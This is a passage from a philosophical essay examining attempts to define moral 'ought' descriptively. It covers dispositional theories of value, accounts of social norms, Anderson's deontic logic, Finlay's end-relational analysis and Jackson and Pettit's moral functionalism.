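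Even if Lewis is right, he has defined value, not obligation. In the symposium where Lewis's paper first appeared, *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989), Michael Smith says that a theory of rightness would have to be derived partly from a theory of value like Lewis's. The derivation isn't trivial, since most of us would value a stranger's giving away a kidney, though she has no duty to do it. One could try putting Lewis's definition into Mill's, so that an act is wrong if we would value people's being blamed for it. This removes Mill's "ought", but it probably gives the wrong answer about the fragile Ann, since we might well value her being left in peace.

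One large advantage of theories like these over the crude rule is that they help explain why moral judgments motivate people. Smith sets out three claims that all seem plausible: moral judgments express beliefs, anyone who makes one has some motive to act on it, and motives involve desires. But a belief about how things are doesn't seem to guarantee any desire. The connection is easier to understand if the belief is about what we ourselves would want under better conditions. An employer who thinks he would want to pay if he imagined the matter properly, but doesn't want to, is at odds with himself in a way he wouldn't be if he merely thought the servants would resent him. Smith allows that the motive can disappear when someone is depressed or exhausted, but he calls that person irrational, which is arguably a normative description.

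Both theories also assume that people would respond alike. *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* describes what follows if they wouldn't. If a value has to elicit the response in everybody, there may be no values. If each person's responses instead determine what is a value for her, something can be a value for me or for you, but not simply a value. Firth's definition raises the same problem because it requires "any" ideal observer to react the same way, so it doesn't count Ann's act as wrong if two ideal observers would react differently to her.

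### Social norms

Some philosophers define social norms by the attitudes people actually have. According to Cristina Bicchieri's *The Grammar of Society* (2006), a rule is, roughly, a social norm in a population if enough people know of it and prefer to follow it on the condition that they have two expectations. The empirical expectation is that enough others follow the rule. The normative expectation is that enough others expect them to follow it, and may be prepared to punish them if they don't.

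Suppose the rule is that friends repay small loans, and Ann owes Bob fifty pounds. She prefers to repay him if she thinks most of her friends repay such loans and expect her to do the same. If she found out that none of them did, she would happily keep the money. A norm of this kind can exist even when nobody follows it, because people may have the conditional preference without the expectations it depends on. Bicchieri contrasts such norms with moral commitments, which don't depend in the same way on what other people do.

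In *Explaining Norms* (2013), Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood reject the emphasis on behaviour. They hold that a principle is a norm in a group if and only if a significant proportion of the members have the corresponding normative attitudes, and a significant proportion know that the attitudes are this widespread. Normative attitudes include judging that people must or must not do something.

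The two accounts give different results in some cases. Suppose everyone in an office signs birthday cards because each person thinks the others demand it, though privately nobody thinks anyone has to. Bicchieri's conditions can all be met here, so on her account there is a norm. On the rival account there isn't, because nobody has the required attitude. Suppose instead that all of Ann's friends think people must repay loans, and know that the others think so, but wouldn't repay even if everyone else did. Then there is a norm on the rival account but not on Bicchieri's.

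Neither book offers its definition as a translation of the moral "ought". It would be a poor one, since a group can have a terrible norm and a person can recognise a norm without embracing it. Smith discusses an example of the second problem from Philippa Foot. Etiquette requires a reply in the third person to a letter written in the third person, and someone who replies in the first person has broken the rule whether or not he cares about it. He can accept that the norm exists and go on writing letters as he likes.

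### "Ought" inside a report of belief

In *Norms in the Wild* (2016), Bicchieri describes normative expectations as beliefs that most people think one *ought* to conform. Her definition of "social norm" contains a normative word, but it is still descriptive because, like the anthropologist's note about lying, it only reports what people think. It also isn't circular, because "social norm" doesn't occur in it. But such a report doesn't help define "ought", just as "what people think is wrong" didn't help define "wrong".

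Replacing "believe one ought" with "expect, prefer and may punish", as the wording of Bicchieri's earlier book suggests, would remove "ought" from the definition, but it seems to let extortion count as a norm. A gang that collects protection money expects shopkeepers to pay, prefers them to, and breaks the windows of those who don't. The shopkeepers may each prefer to pay as long as the others do. The natural way to distinguish this from a norm is to point out that nobody thinks the shopkeepers *ought* to pay. Brennan and his co-authors can say this because they include normative attitudes in their definition. A reductionist who wants to say it needs to describe those attitudes without using "ought".

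### Guilt, resentment and circularity

One obvious way to describe moral obligation in non-normative terms is to appeal to feelings like guilt and indignation. Alston, in *Moral Attitudes and Moral Judgments*, argues that this is circular. His main target is the view that making a moral judgment is expressing a moral attitude, but he says the argument applies equally to analyses that mention the moral attitudes of an impartial observer.

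Alston begins by noting that not every attitude for or against something is moral, such as a preference for Münster cheese over Camembert. Charles Stevenson and Richard Brandt had suggested that we can recognise moral attitudes by the feelings that go with them. Someone who merely dislikes what Ann did will be annoyed, while someone who morally disapproves will be indignant, and will feel guilty if he does the same thing himself. Alston thinks no common sensation can be what makes indignation a moral feeling and annoyance not, because remorse, indignation and moral admiration feel enormously different from one another. We generally tell emotions apart by the thoughts involved in them. Disappointment, for example, differs from grief because it involves the thought that something good one expected didn't happen. Similarly, he argues, to be indignant at Ann is to feel as one does because one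 is prepared to judge that she acted wrongly.

If he is right, Firth's definition has a circularity problem. The observer's disapproval involves judging that the act is wrong, which by the definition means judging that any ideal observer would disapprove of it, so the observer would have to work out his own reaction before he could react.

A reductionist can reply that feelings don't depend on judgments so closely. Someone brought up to think dancing sinful may still feel guilty at a dance, and recognise the feeling as guilt, years after she has stopped believing that dancing is wrong. Perhaps we could identify guilt by its usual causes and effects, such as having hurt someone, wanting to hide, and wanting to make amends. Allan Gibbard, the non-cognitivist, takes roughly this approach. The reply has some force, but the dancer's case isn't conclusive. Alston could say that we call her feeling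 guilt only because it is the feeling she had when she believed that. A list of causes and effects would also need to distinguish guilt from embarrassment, which can make people hide and apologise too.

Alston considers another way to avoid the circle, which is to identify moral attitudes by the reasons that bear on them. An attitude might count as moral if only facts about other people's interests are relevant to whether it is justified. He suspects that this assumes a moral position, since someone who thinks that morality is about God's will would disagree with it. "Justified" would also need a descriptive explanation. A third possibility is to accept the circle and say that "wrong" and "indignation" can only be explained together, which may well be true but gives up on the reduction.

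### Whether "ideal" is a normative word

Firth said that he didn't mean "ideal" as praise for the observer, though it sounds like praise, and compared his use of the word to talk of a perfect vacuum or a frictionless machine. The observer has certain traits to an extreme degree, and the definition doesn't include the claim that these traits are good. This is a fair reply as far as the list of traits is concerned, since we could replace the word "ideal" with the list.

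The harder problem is how to choose the ideal observer's traits. *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory* (Campbell 2018) adds benevolence, which Firth left out. This could matter to Ann if she is poor and Bob is rich. A benevolent observer might not mind her keeping the fifty pounds, while one who is normal but not especially kind might disapprove. If we ask which observer is better at judging moral questions, or whose reaction ought to count, we are using normative words to choose the definition.

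People can use all sorts of considerations to find a definition without including them in it, so the definition itself need not be normative. But the defender has to claim that one of the lists is already part of what "wrong" means, and that everyone who prefers another list has misunderstood the word. This is hard to believe when those people are competent speakers who have thought about the subject at length.

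*Virtues, Ideal Observers, and the Foundations of Normativity* (2001) offers a way to choose the ideal traits without an independent standard. They are the traits that semi-ideal observers would consider ideal, and what healthy human beings consider ideal determines who the semi-ideal observers are. The choice therefore eventually depends on facts about what healthy people think. The proposal requires a descriptive account of health, which may be available. It also requires an account of what it is to *consider* a trait ideal, since "ideal" is another normative word inside a report of belief.

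### Whether a true biconditional gives the meaning

Suppose that some such biconditional is true in every possible case. It still might not say what "ought" means. Will Sawin (2011), in *A Defense of Naive Metaethics*, illustrates this with an AI that wants to find out what Bob means by "water". It could show him samples and ask, but Bob might mix up his words or hallucinate. So it gives him all the time, intelligence and other resources he wants, and waits for his decision. Sawin accepts that the following is true:

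Something counts as water in Bob's language if and only if Bob would call it water after using whatever time, intelligence and other help he wanted.

But this can't be what Bob means by "water". If it were, then to decide whether the stuff in a glass was water, he would have to decide whether he would decide that it was, and so on, without ever examining the stuff itself. Sawin concludes that "This is water" is about the substance alone, not also about Bob's mind. He thinks the same goes for morality, so "I ought to do X" doesn't mean that I would think I ought to do X if I were smarter.

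A commenter on Sawin's post makes the point with arithmetic. We could build a process that extrapolates people's thinking until it produces the trillionth digit of pi. Even if that process were completely reliable, someone who asks what the trillionth digit is isn't asking what the process outputs.

The regress in Sawin's example arises because Bob is deciding whether to apply the word being defined. Some words can be explained by people's responses without a regress. "Nauseating", for example, means roughly "apt to make people feel sick", and people can feel sick without deciding whether anything is nauseating. Lewis's definition also avoids the regress, because one can desire to desire something without first deciding that it is a value. Firth's avoids it only if the observer can disapprove of an act without judging it wrong, which depends on the answer to Alston.

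Even without a regress, there is some reason to think that "wrong" isn't like "nauseating". If a drug changed everyone's stomach so that milk made us all sick, milk would become nauseating. But few people would say that cruelty would become a value if a drug made everyone value it. Lewis maintained that his theory doesn't quite imply that different dispositions would have made different things values, but he admitted that it "comes too close for comfort".

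Luke Muehlhauser, whose posts Sawin was criticising, doubted that we should be looking for the existing meaning. In *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism*, he compares moral disputes to the question whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. It does if "sound" means vibrations in the air, but not if it means an experience in someone's brain. Once we have said which we mean, there is nothing left to argue about. He suggests treating moral words the same way. If someone stipulates that "better" means "tends to maximise the well-being of conscious creatures", we can investigate which of two societies is better, and it is out of place to object that this isn't what "better" means.

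Stipulating a meaning is legitimate and common in law and textbooks, but it doesn't settle moral disagreements as easily as it settles the one about the tree. The discussion under Sawin's post includes an example of two board members who disagree about what their institute should build. One stipulates that "should" means "is required by certain rules", and the other that it means "maximises a certain quantity". Their statements could then both be true, but they would still disagree about which thing to build, since the institute can't build both. A commenter there suggests that a disagreement is substantive if it makes a difference to what to do in at least one possible situation, and the board members' disagreement meets that test.

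Muehlhauser concedes part of this. He suspects that a stipulated definition of "ought" never matches what the speaker meant by the word, and he doesn't think speakers can discover what they meant by introspection. He proposes looking for it by studying the mental processes that lead people to ask moral questions, though he says nobody yet knows in detail how to do this.

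## Defining "ought" as what an end or the avoidance of a violation requires

Definitions in terms of attitudes have to specify whose attitudes count. One way to avoid this question is to treat "ought" as a relative of "must", the word for what is necessary. "To board this train you must have a ticket" means that nobody gets on the train without one, and it doesn't mention anyone's attitudes. The American logician Alan Ross Anderson thought an obligation is whatever is necessary to avoid a violation. Stephen Finlay, who co-wrote *Conceptual Analysis in Metaethics*, thinks "ought" concerns what is most likely, given that some end comes about.

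### Anderson's definition

"Obligatory", "permissible" and "forbidden" are related much as "necessary", "possible" and "impossible" are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic*, philosophers noticed this as early as the fourteenth century. An act is permissible if it isn't obligatory to refrain from it, just as something is possible if it isn't necessarily false. But "obligatory" can't simply mean "necessary", because whatever is necessary is true, while people often fail to meet their obligations.

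In a paper of 1958, Anderson dealt with this difference by adding a single sentence, V, which stands for "a violation has occurred" or "there is a sanction". If □ means "necessarily" and O means "it is obligatory that", his definition is

Op = □(¬p → V)

In other words, Ann is obligated to repay Bob if and only if, necessarily, there is a violation if she doesn't. Smiley's *Relative necessity* explains Anderson's idea by saying that an action is obligatory if omitting it entails that an unspecified penalty applies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic*, the Swedish philosopher Stig Kanger independently reached an equivalent definition in a typescript that was circulating by 1950. He started from the opposite of V, a sentence d meaning that people have met all the relevant normative demands, and defined p as obligatory if, necessarily, p is true whenever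 d is.

"Necessarily" must be limited here to the situations in which Ann borrowed the money and promised to return it. If it covered every possible situation, it would include some in which she never borrowed anything and so can keep her fifty pounds without violating anything.

Anderson also assumed that V is avoidable, or ¬□V. It follows that p and not-p can't both be obligatory. Suppose they were:

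1. □(¬p → V), because p is obligatory.
2. □(p → V), because not-p is obligatory.
3. □V, because in every possible situation either p or not-p is true, and V follows from each.

Step 3 contradicts the assumption that V is avoidable.

This may not be a welcome result. Someone might promise one friend to come to a meeting and promise another to stay away. Many people would say that she has two obligations and can't meet both, but on Anderson's definition this is a contradiction. He could reply that one obligation overrides the other. He can't easily allow the conflict by dropping the assumption that V is avoidable, because an unavoidable V follows from anything, so her conflicting promises would make every act obligatory, including burning down her house.

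### Ross's paradox

The definition also has a consequence that Alf Ross had pointed out in 1941 as a problem for logics of this kind. Suppose you ought to post a letter. Let p mean that you post it and b mean that you burn it.

1. □(¬p → V), because you ought to post it.
2. □(¬(p ∨ b) → ¬p), because if you neither post nor burn the letter, you don't post it.
3. □(¬(p ∨ b) → V), from 1 and 2.

By the definition, line 3 means that you ought to post the letter or burn it. This is strange, because you could fulfil that obligation by burning the letter. The same argument works for any other act, so you also ought to post the letter or set fire to the post office.

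A defender of the definition can reply that it doesn't make burning the letter acceptable, because someone who burns the letter has still failed to post it, and so there is still a violation. The defender might add that "You ought to post it or burn it" is true but misleading, like saying the keys are in the kitchen or the car when you know they are in the kitchen. I think this reply would be reasonable if the only question were which sentences are true. But someone who hears that she ought to post the letter or burn it will normally conclude that either would do, and this inference seems to be part of how people use "ought" to give advice.

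A related problem is that the definition makes anything necessary obligatory. Since 7 can't fail to be prime, there is no possible situation in which it isn't prime and V is false, so it is obligatory that 7 is prime. Anderson later changed the kind of "if" in his definition. *Anderson's Relevant Deontic and Eubouliatic Systems* (Lokhorst 2008) describes his 1967 version, in which p is obligatory if not-p implies V by relevant implication. This kind of implication requires the first sentence to bear on the second. Arithmetic has no bearing on violations, so the obligation about 7 disappears. Ross's paradox remains, because in the system set out in *Andersonian Deontic Logic, Propositional Quantification, and Mally* (Lokhorst 2006), "you post it" still implies "you post it or burn it", and whatever an obligatory thing implies is also obligatory.

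In *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025) claim to resolve such paradoxes by programming obligations as constraints, which exclude any situation in which someone breaks them. But even if this works, it doesn't define obligation, since the programmer has to know which constraints to write.

### Whether V is descriptive

None of these derivations depends on what V means. If V meant "it will rain tomorrow", p and not-p still couldn't both be obligatory, because rain is avoidable, but "obligatory" would apply to whatever is necessary for a dry day. The logic alone therefore doesn't reduce obligation to anything. A reductionist also needs a descriptive meaning for V that makes the definition true.

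Suppose V means that someone actually punishes the offender. Ann then has an obligation to repay Bob only if, necessarily, someone punishes her if she keeps the money. But she could keep it and escape abroad, so by this definition she has no obligation. This is worse than Austin's sanction theory of law, which required only the smallest chance of harm, whereas Anderson's definition requires harm in every situation that "necessarily" covers. The definition also makes it always obligatory that V be false, because it is trivially necessary that if V is true, V is true. If V means punishment, then it ought to be the case that nobody punishes anyone, whatever they have done.

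The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Anderson's V initially stood for something like "the sanction has been invoked" or "there is a liability to sanction". Liability fits Ann's case better, but only if "liable" has the normative sense that caused trouble for Bentham. We also seem to have some obligations, perhaps including giving to charity, that nobody has a right to punish us for neglecting.

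If V instead means that someone has done wrong, the definition gives the right answers about Ann, but it is circular. Lokhorst lists various readings of the opposite constant, which he calls *e* and which is true when V is false. They include "the good thing", "what morality requires", "the law" and "it is not the case that all hell breaks loose". He remarks that most of these "sound like poetry rather than logic", and proves that in a wide range of such systems *e* is equivalent to "all obligations are fulfilled". In terms of V, the proof is short:

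- Suppose there is no violation. Then everything obligatory is true, because if any of it were false there would be a violation.
- Suppose that everything obligatory is true. It is obligatory that there be no violation, so there is none.

Lokhorst concludes that we should read *e* as "all obligations are fulfilled". The proof doesn't seem to justify this as a claim about meaning, because it also works if V means rain, and "it will not rain tomorrow" doesn't mean that everyone will fulfil their obligations. The proof does show that a descriptive V would have to be true exactly when someone has failed in an obligation, and finding such a description is about as hard as defining "obligation". Lokhorst also shows that in sufficiently strong systems one can start with O, define *e* as "everything obligatory is true", and derive Anderson's definition as a theorem. The formal connection therefore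 doesn't show that violation is more basic than obligation.

One descriptive reading that avoids these problems is that V means someone has broken a rule on a particular list, such as the rules Ann's village accepts. Ann then has an obligation to repay Bob if the rules and the facts about the loan together require it. This is a good account of "obligatory according to the village's rules", which is the kind of thing an anthropologist reports, but it leaves open whether Ann ought to follow those rules.

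### Finlay's account of instrumental "ought"

Finlay's account has the same structure as Kanger's definition, but any end can replace the sentence about normative demands. In *Oughts and Ends*, Finlay (2009) begins with sentences like "In order to earn money, you must have a job." On his view, this means that you have a job in every possible situation where the relevant circumstances hold and you earn money. "Must" has its ordinary meaning here, and "in order to" adds the end to the circumstances.

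"Ought" is weaker than "must". If you must take the early train to get there on time, then you ought to take it. But you may also be someone who ought to take it because it is more reliable, although the later train might get you there too. Finlay therefore looks for an ordinary "ought" of the right strength, and finds it in "It ought to rain tomorrow", which means roughly that rain is more likely than the alternative. Most moral philosophers think that this is a different sense of the word. Finlay thinks that it is the same sense, and that adding an end gives us the "ought" of advice:

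It ought to be that p, in order that e, if and only if p is more likely than any relevant alternative, given the circumstances and given that e comes about.

Suppose the end is Bob's having his fifty pounds by Friday. Ann can make a bank transfer, which arrives on time in 90 per cent of cases, or post a cheque, which arrives on time in 60 per cent. Imagine 100 people in her position, of whom 50 use each method. The money arrives on time from 45 of those who make transfers and 30 of those who post cheques, or 75 people altogether. So

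P(transfer | e) = 45/75 = 0.6

P(cheque | e) = 30/75 = 0.4

Given that Bob gets his money on time, a transfer is the more likely method, so we correctly conclude that Ann ought to make one.

Now suppose that people in Ann's position are set in their ways, and 90 of the 100 post cheques. The money arrives on time from 54 of them, and from 9 of the 10 who make transfers. So

P(cheque | e) = 54/63 ≈ 0.86

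The formula now implies that Ann ought to post a cheque, although a cheque is less likely to arrive. Finlay recognises this problem. What Ann ought to do shouldn't depend on what she is likely to do. His solution is that when we give advice, we treat the other person's decision as completely open, so we leave her habits out of the circumstances and count each option as equally likely beforehand. By Bayes' theorem, for any option a,

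P(a | e) = P(e | a) × P(a) / P(e)

If P(a) is the same for every option a, the option most likely given success is also the one that makes success most likely.

This solves the problem, but it makes the "ought" of advice less like the "ought" of forecasts. A forecaster who says that it ought to rain tomorrow uses what she knows about how often it rains. She would be a poor forecaster if she started by treating rain and sunshine as equally likely. Finlay can say that "ought" has one meaning and that speakers hold different circumstances fixed, as they do with "must". That is plausible, though he calls his formula for the "ought" of forecasts only a first approximation.

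People also care about more than the chance of success. In one of Finlay's examples, Max wants to evade arrest, and the surest way might be to shoot himself in the head. Nobody would conclude that he ought to. Finlay replies that the end we have in mind is really that Max evades arrest *unharmed*, or that suicide isn't among the relevant alternatives. By "relevant" he means only relevant to the conversation, which he thinks can be defined without normative terms. A more serious worry is that some philosophers explain probability as how strongly a person ought to believe something, which would make Finlay's definition circular. He rejects that view of probability, and his reduction works only if he is right.

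### Obligations for people who lack the end

Most philosophers find this account of "In order to evade arrest, Max ought to mingle with the crowd" more plausible than a similar account of "Ann ought to repay Bob". Ann may not care whether Bob gets his money, but moral obligations are supposed to bind people regardless of what they want.

The formula doesn't mention what anyone wants, so this isn't yet an objection to it. Mingling with the crowd can be Max's best way to evade arrest even if he has decided to give himself up. The difficulty is that you would withdraw your advice to mingle with the crowd if you learned of his decision, but Ann's friend won't withdraw his remark when he learns that she doesn't care about Bob. If anything, he will repeat it more firmly. It is hard to see why he would if he were only telling her how to achieve something she doesn't want.

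Finlay's reply uses Paul Grice's work on how speakers communicate more than their words mean. If someone says "ought" without mentioning an end, his hearers look for an obvious one, which by default is an end that everyone present cares about. So when Ann's friend just says that she ought to repay Bob, he speaks as if she shared his concern that lenders should get their money back, though they both know she doesn't. Speaking as if something were true of a person can be a way of demanding it, as when a parent says, "In this family, we do not belch at the dinner table!" On this account, the friend's words mean something about probabilities, and he puts pressure on Ann to care by speaking as if she already did.

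This explains quite well why moral remarks can feel like demands, but it works less well when nobody is making a demand. Suppose Bob lies awake wondering whether Ann ought to repay him, now that she has lost her job. He knows that her paying is the best way for him to get his money, so he must be wondering about something else. Finlay would look for a further end that prompts Bob to wonder, such as doing what he will regret least. That may be so, but it seems at least as likely that Bob wants to know what Ann owes him, whether or not he will regret the answer.

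Finlay considers a harder case, in which Cepheus has only two ends, to save his kingdom and to save his daughter, and must sacrifice one of them. Cepheus asks which he ought to choose. He can't be asking about the best way to achieve either end, and he has no other ends. Finlay accepts that, on his theory, Cepheus has no normative question to ask and can only decide what to do.

Statements about ultimate ends cause a similar problem. "Suffering ought not to be inflicted on innocent people" doesn't seem to be about a means to anything else, so Finlay suggests reading it as "In order that suffering not be inflicted on innocent people, it ought not to be inflicted on them." This is trivially true, but he notes that people also use trivial truths like "It ain't over till it's over" to make a point. But on this reading, a sadist who says that innocent people *ought* to suffer can also claim to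 be stating a trivial truth, relative to the end that they suffer. Finlay accepts that people who disagree about basic moral questions may not be contradicting each other, and that the conflict is between their attitudes and demands, but many people will think that the sadist has said something false.

An end may itself be described in normative words. One of Finlay's own examples is "In order that I fulfill my duty, I have to sentence you to death." His account of "have to" works here but leaves "duty" unreduced. Similarly, he suggests that someone who says "You ought not to believe a contradiction" may have in mind the end of avoiding irrationality, and "irrationality" is arguably a normative word. Finlay notes that the linguist Angelika Kratzer gave a similar account of "must" and "can" while leaving duty and goodness unanalysed. One could therefore agree that "ought" is always relative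 to something but hold that the moral "ought" is relative to what duty requires. That would be circular in the same way as Anderson's definition when V means wrongdoing. To complete the reduction, Finlay needs to specify the ends behind moral uses of "ought" in descriptive words.

### Whether the meaning of "ought" settles what people owe

McKeown-Green, Pettigrove and Webster (2012), in *Conjuring Ethics from Words*, object to drawing conclusions about morality from the meanings of words, and Finlay is one of their main targets. Finlay claims that his account covers even Kant's ethics, which he reads as being about what we must do *in order that* we can will our maxims as universal law. They reply that the possibility of rephrasing a moral theory this way may show only that language is flexible. Ann might repay Bob because she promised, or in order that there be one more kept promise in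 the world. They agree with Michael Stocker that the difference between what a person acts from and what she acts for is morally important, and that rephrasing everything in terms of ends obscures it. To decide whether the rephrasing has lost anything, Finlay must already have views about obligation, so he can't get those views from the rephrasing.

They compare this with a New Zealander learning the American word "drugstore". Analysing it into "drug" and "store" won't help her much, and no word from home quite matches, because a drugstore may sell medicine like a chemist, milk like a dairy and beer like a bottle shop. She will probably master the word only after visiting some drugstores, so she learns its meaning partly by finding out about the thing. They think the same may be true of moral words.

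This objection is convincing against any argument that moves straight from a simple theory of "ought" to a theory of what people owe one another, but it does less damage to a claim about meaning alone. A linguist can test Finlay's formula against what competent speakers say about Max and Ann without deciding whether Ann really ought to pay. But even if the formula passed every such test, someone could accept it and still believe that one end, such as respect for other people, has authority over everyone, including those who don't care about it. Finlay denies that any end has such authority, but his formula doesn't imply that he is right. In *Defining Normativity*, which he calls partly a "mea culpa", Finlay admits that his 2014 book paid too little attention to the different things "normativity" can mean, and that this invited doubts about his claim to have analysed it.

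## Defining all the moral words together by their place in common morality

Most of the definitions discussed so far take one moral word at a time, and several fail because they contain another normative word. Mill explained "wrong" with "ought to suffer", and Anderson's "violation" gave the right answers only when it meant wrongdoing. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit have argued since the 1990s that the remedy is to define all the moral words at once. Jackson and Pettit (2023) restate this view in *Moral Functionalism*. They hold that a moral word gets its meaning from its place in common morality, which they call folk morality and treat as a theory that ordinary people already hold.

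Defining the moral words together need not be circular, because it is possible to work out what several words mean together without knowing any of them beforehand. Suppose you read in a letter that, at a college you have never visited, the Warden lives over the gate and appoints the Bursar, who pays the cooks. You can conclude that somebody lives over the gate and appoints somebody else, who pays the cooks. This describes both people without using either title, and you could use it to find the Warden.

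Frank Ramsey invented the technique, and David Lewis turned it into a general method for defining the terms of a theory. Philosophers of mind then applied it to words like "pain". On their account, "pain" means roughly the state that injuries cause and that makes people wince and want it to stop. Jackson and Pettit took this as their model for "right", "wrong" and "ought".

### Three kinds of clause

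Jackson and Pettit divide common morality into three kinds of clause. One kind, the input clause, goes from a description to a moral label. Their examples are that killing is typically wrong, that inflicting suffering is bad, and that telling the truth is very often what one ought to do.

Internal role clauses connect moral words with one another. One candidate is that a person ought to do the best of the options available to her. Some people reject this because doing the best can be very demanding, but they would probably agree that it is always permissible, which is another clause of the same kind.

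Output clauses describe how moral beliefs affect behaviour. For example, people who believe they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians. Philosophers disagree about how strong the connection is. Some think anyone who believes she ought to do something must have some inclination to do it, while others think only that people often do what they believe they ought to.

This structure resembles Alf Ross's account of ownership, but Ross concluded that "ownership" names nothing, while Jackson and Pettit conclude that a moral word names whatever property fills its place in the theory. Their account also has an advantage over Ross's because its output clauses describe only what people with a certain belief tend to do, whereas his legal consequences still contained the word "shall".

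Collecting common sayings is not enough to find the clauses. Robinson points out in *Moral Functionalism, Ethical Quasi-Relativism, and the Canberra Plan* that people repeat truisms from religion or popular science that have little effect on how they apply the words. (The "Canberra Plan" is a nickname for the kind of philosophy that Jackson practises.) Philosophers therefore usually describe particular cases and ask what it would be correct to say about them. This method assumes that competent speakers will give much the same answers.

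### A theory with two moral words

Common morality is too long to write out, but five clauses are enough to show the method. Here "right" has its strong sense, in which a right act is one that a person ought to do.

1. Repaying a loan on time is right.
2. Hurting someone for fun is wrong.
3. An act is right if and only if leaving it undone is wrong.
4. No act is both right and wrong.
5. People who believe that an act is right tend to do it.

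The first two are input clauses, the next two are internal, and the last is an output clause.

To apply the method, first rewrite the clauses so that the moral words name properties, with "has rightness" in place of "is right". Then join the clauses into one long sentence, T(rightness, wrongness). Next, replace "rightness" with the variable x and "wrongness" with y wherever they occur. Finally, say that some properties make the result true:

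∃x ∃y T(x, y)

In words, there are properties x and y such that repaying a loan on time has x, hurting someone for fun has y, an act has x if and only if leaving it undone has y, no act has both, and people who believe that an act has x tend to do it. This is the Ramsey sentence of the theory. The definition of "right" follows the same pattern as Jackson and Pettit's:

An act a is right if and only if ∃x ∃y (a has x ∧ T(x, y))

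So to be right is to have a property that occupies the place of rightness in the theory. The definition of "wrong" is the same except that it has "a has y" instead of "a has x".

The words "right" and "wrong" do not appear on the right-hand side of the "if and only if". "Loan" is a doubtful case, since a loan is money that one is supposed to return. Jackson counts doubtful words as normative, so clause 1 should instead mention money that someone accepted after saying she would return it by a certain day. With that change, the right-hand side contains only words for acts, beliefs and tendencies.

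The moral word has also disappeared from the description of what people believe. Clause 5 used to mention people who believe that an act is *right*, and now it mentions people who believe that an act has x. Bicchieri's definition of a social norm, by contrast, still contains "ought" in its description of what people expect.

But the replacement also changes what the clause requires. Suppose the property in the place of rightness turns out to be producing the most happiness. The new clause then implies that people who believe an act will produce the most happiness tend to do it. Someone might believe this about punishing an innocent man but have no inclination to do it, because she doesn't think it would be right. The original clause was about people who think of an act as right, while the new one is about people who believe it has a certain property, however they think of that property. Jackson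 and Pettit seem to accept this consequence. They say that to win the argument, the defenders of happiness would have to convince us, among other things, that believing an act maximises expected happiness is connected to motivation in the right way.

The definition doesn't specify which property occupies the place of rightness, just as the description of the Warden doesn't include a name. That property could be producing the most happiness, respecting people's rights, or something nobody has thought of. Jackson and Pettit think moral philosophers are arguing about which property it is.

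### Arguing about utilitarianism

They believe in moral functionalism mainly because it explains how such arguments proceed. Classical utilitarianism holds that one ought always to do whatever produces the most happiness overall. Some critics object that it implies that punishing people we know to be innocent is not wrong in itself, and that it can't justify the special place parents give to their own children. These objections concern input clauses. Others object to an internal clause, saying that it is sometimes permissible to do less than the best. Still others object to an output clause, saying that nobody could live by a theory that gives a person's own concerns no special weight.

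Utilitarians generally admit that their theory appears to conflict with common morality. They argue that the conflict disappears on careful reflection, and sometimes add that evolution explains why we have the intuitions that count against their theory. We might learn from an experiment how popular utilitarianism is, but not whether it is true.

Jackson and Pettit say that if the utilitarians answered every objection, it would be "game over", and they ask what more anyone could want. Their reason is that the utilitarians would then have shown that utilitarianism makes true the clauses that give moral words their meaning.

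This describes the debate well, but the debate may have another explanation. A historian might test a theory about who wrote an anonymous play against all the clues. If the theory fitted them all, nothing would be left to argue about, yet the clues don't give the meaning of "the play's author". Our moral judgments might likewise be evidence about what is right without being part of what "right" means.

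Jackson and Pettit consider a related objection, that the meanings of moral words stay fixed while we argue about the clauses. If two people disagree about whether it is always impermissible to kill intentionally except in self-defence, "impermissible" seems to mean the same thing whoever is right. They reply by asking what fixes the meaning if the clauses don't. Each speaker's intention to mean what other people mean isn't enough, since one can intend this and fail. They also compare moral words with "poisonous". Two people can disagree about which substances are poisonous only if they agree about what it takes to be poisonous.

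The comparison is less helpful than it looks, because people often disagree about what makes an act right. A utilitarian and a critic may agree on all the effects of punishing an innocent man and still disagree about whether those effects make the punishment right. For them to mean the same thing by "right", they must share some other clauses that would settle the question if they thought it through.

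### Mature common morality

People's present opinions are inconsistent, so they can't settle such questions. Suppose the toy theory has a sixth clause, that it is wrong to give money to someone who will use it to hurt people for fun, and Ann finds out that Bob wants his fifty pounds for this purpose. Clause 1 implies that repaying him on time has x, the new clause implies that it has y, and clause 4 implies that no act has both. No pair of properties can satisfy all six clauses, so the Ramsey sentence is false, and no act is right according to the definition. Robinson makes the general point that if we attribute an inconsistent theory to people, we have to conclude that they are talking about nothing.

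To solve this problem, Jackson takes the definitions from mature common morality in his 1998 book *From Metaphysics to Ethics*. Mature common morality is the theory people would reach if they kept debating and reflecting, adjusting their general principles and their judgments about cases to fit each other. For example, people who noticed the problem about Bob might change clause 1 to say that repaying a loan on time is *typically* right. Jackson and Pettit give the real example of the trolley problem, in which one can save several people from a runaway trolley by doing something that kills another person. People's first reactions to different versions often conflict. Jackson and Pettit also expect us to give up some of our present moral attitudes altogether.

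As a result, nobody can write down the definition of "right" yet. A more serious difficulty is that "mature" may be a normative word. If a government drugged everybody into agreement, the debate would end, but we wouldn't call the result mature. Robinson notes that Jackson introduces the idea partly as a story about how common morality *should* evolve, and argues that Jackson needs to explain which constraints on debate distinguish a genuine result from a bogus one. Hatzimoysis (2002), in *Analytical Descriptivism Revisited*, adds that the words people naturally use to describe such a debate, like "rational", "fair" and "critical", must also have a descriptive explanation. Firth faced much the same difficulty in choosing the traits of his ideal observer.

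Jackson could list the constraints descriptively, for example by requiring that everyone have the facts, that nobody be drugged or threatened, and that people revise principles that conflict with one another. But Robinson points out that people must also already be committed to these constraints, at least implicitly. Otherwise the resulting theory won't describe what people mean by "right" today.

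Hatzimoysis also objects that the view makes ordinary moral mistakes look like misuses of language. Suppose someone says that rightness is protecting your friends and harming your enemies. If mature common morality gives the meaning of "right" and implies otherwise, he has contradicted the meaning of the word. Hatzimoysis thinks the remark is meaningful, whatever else is wrong with it.

### The comparison with a long sum

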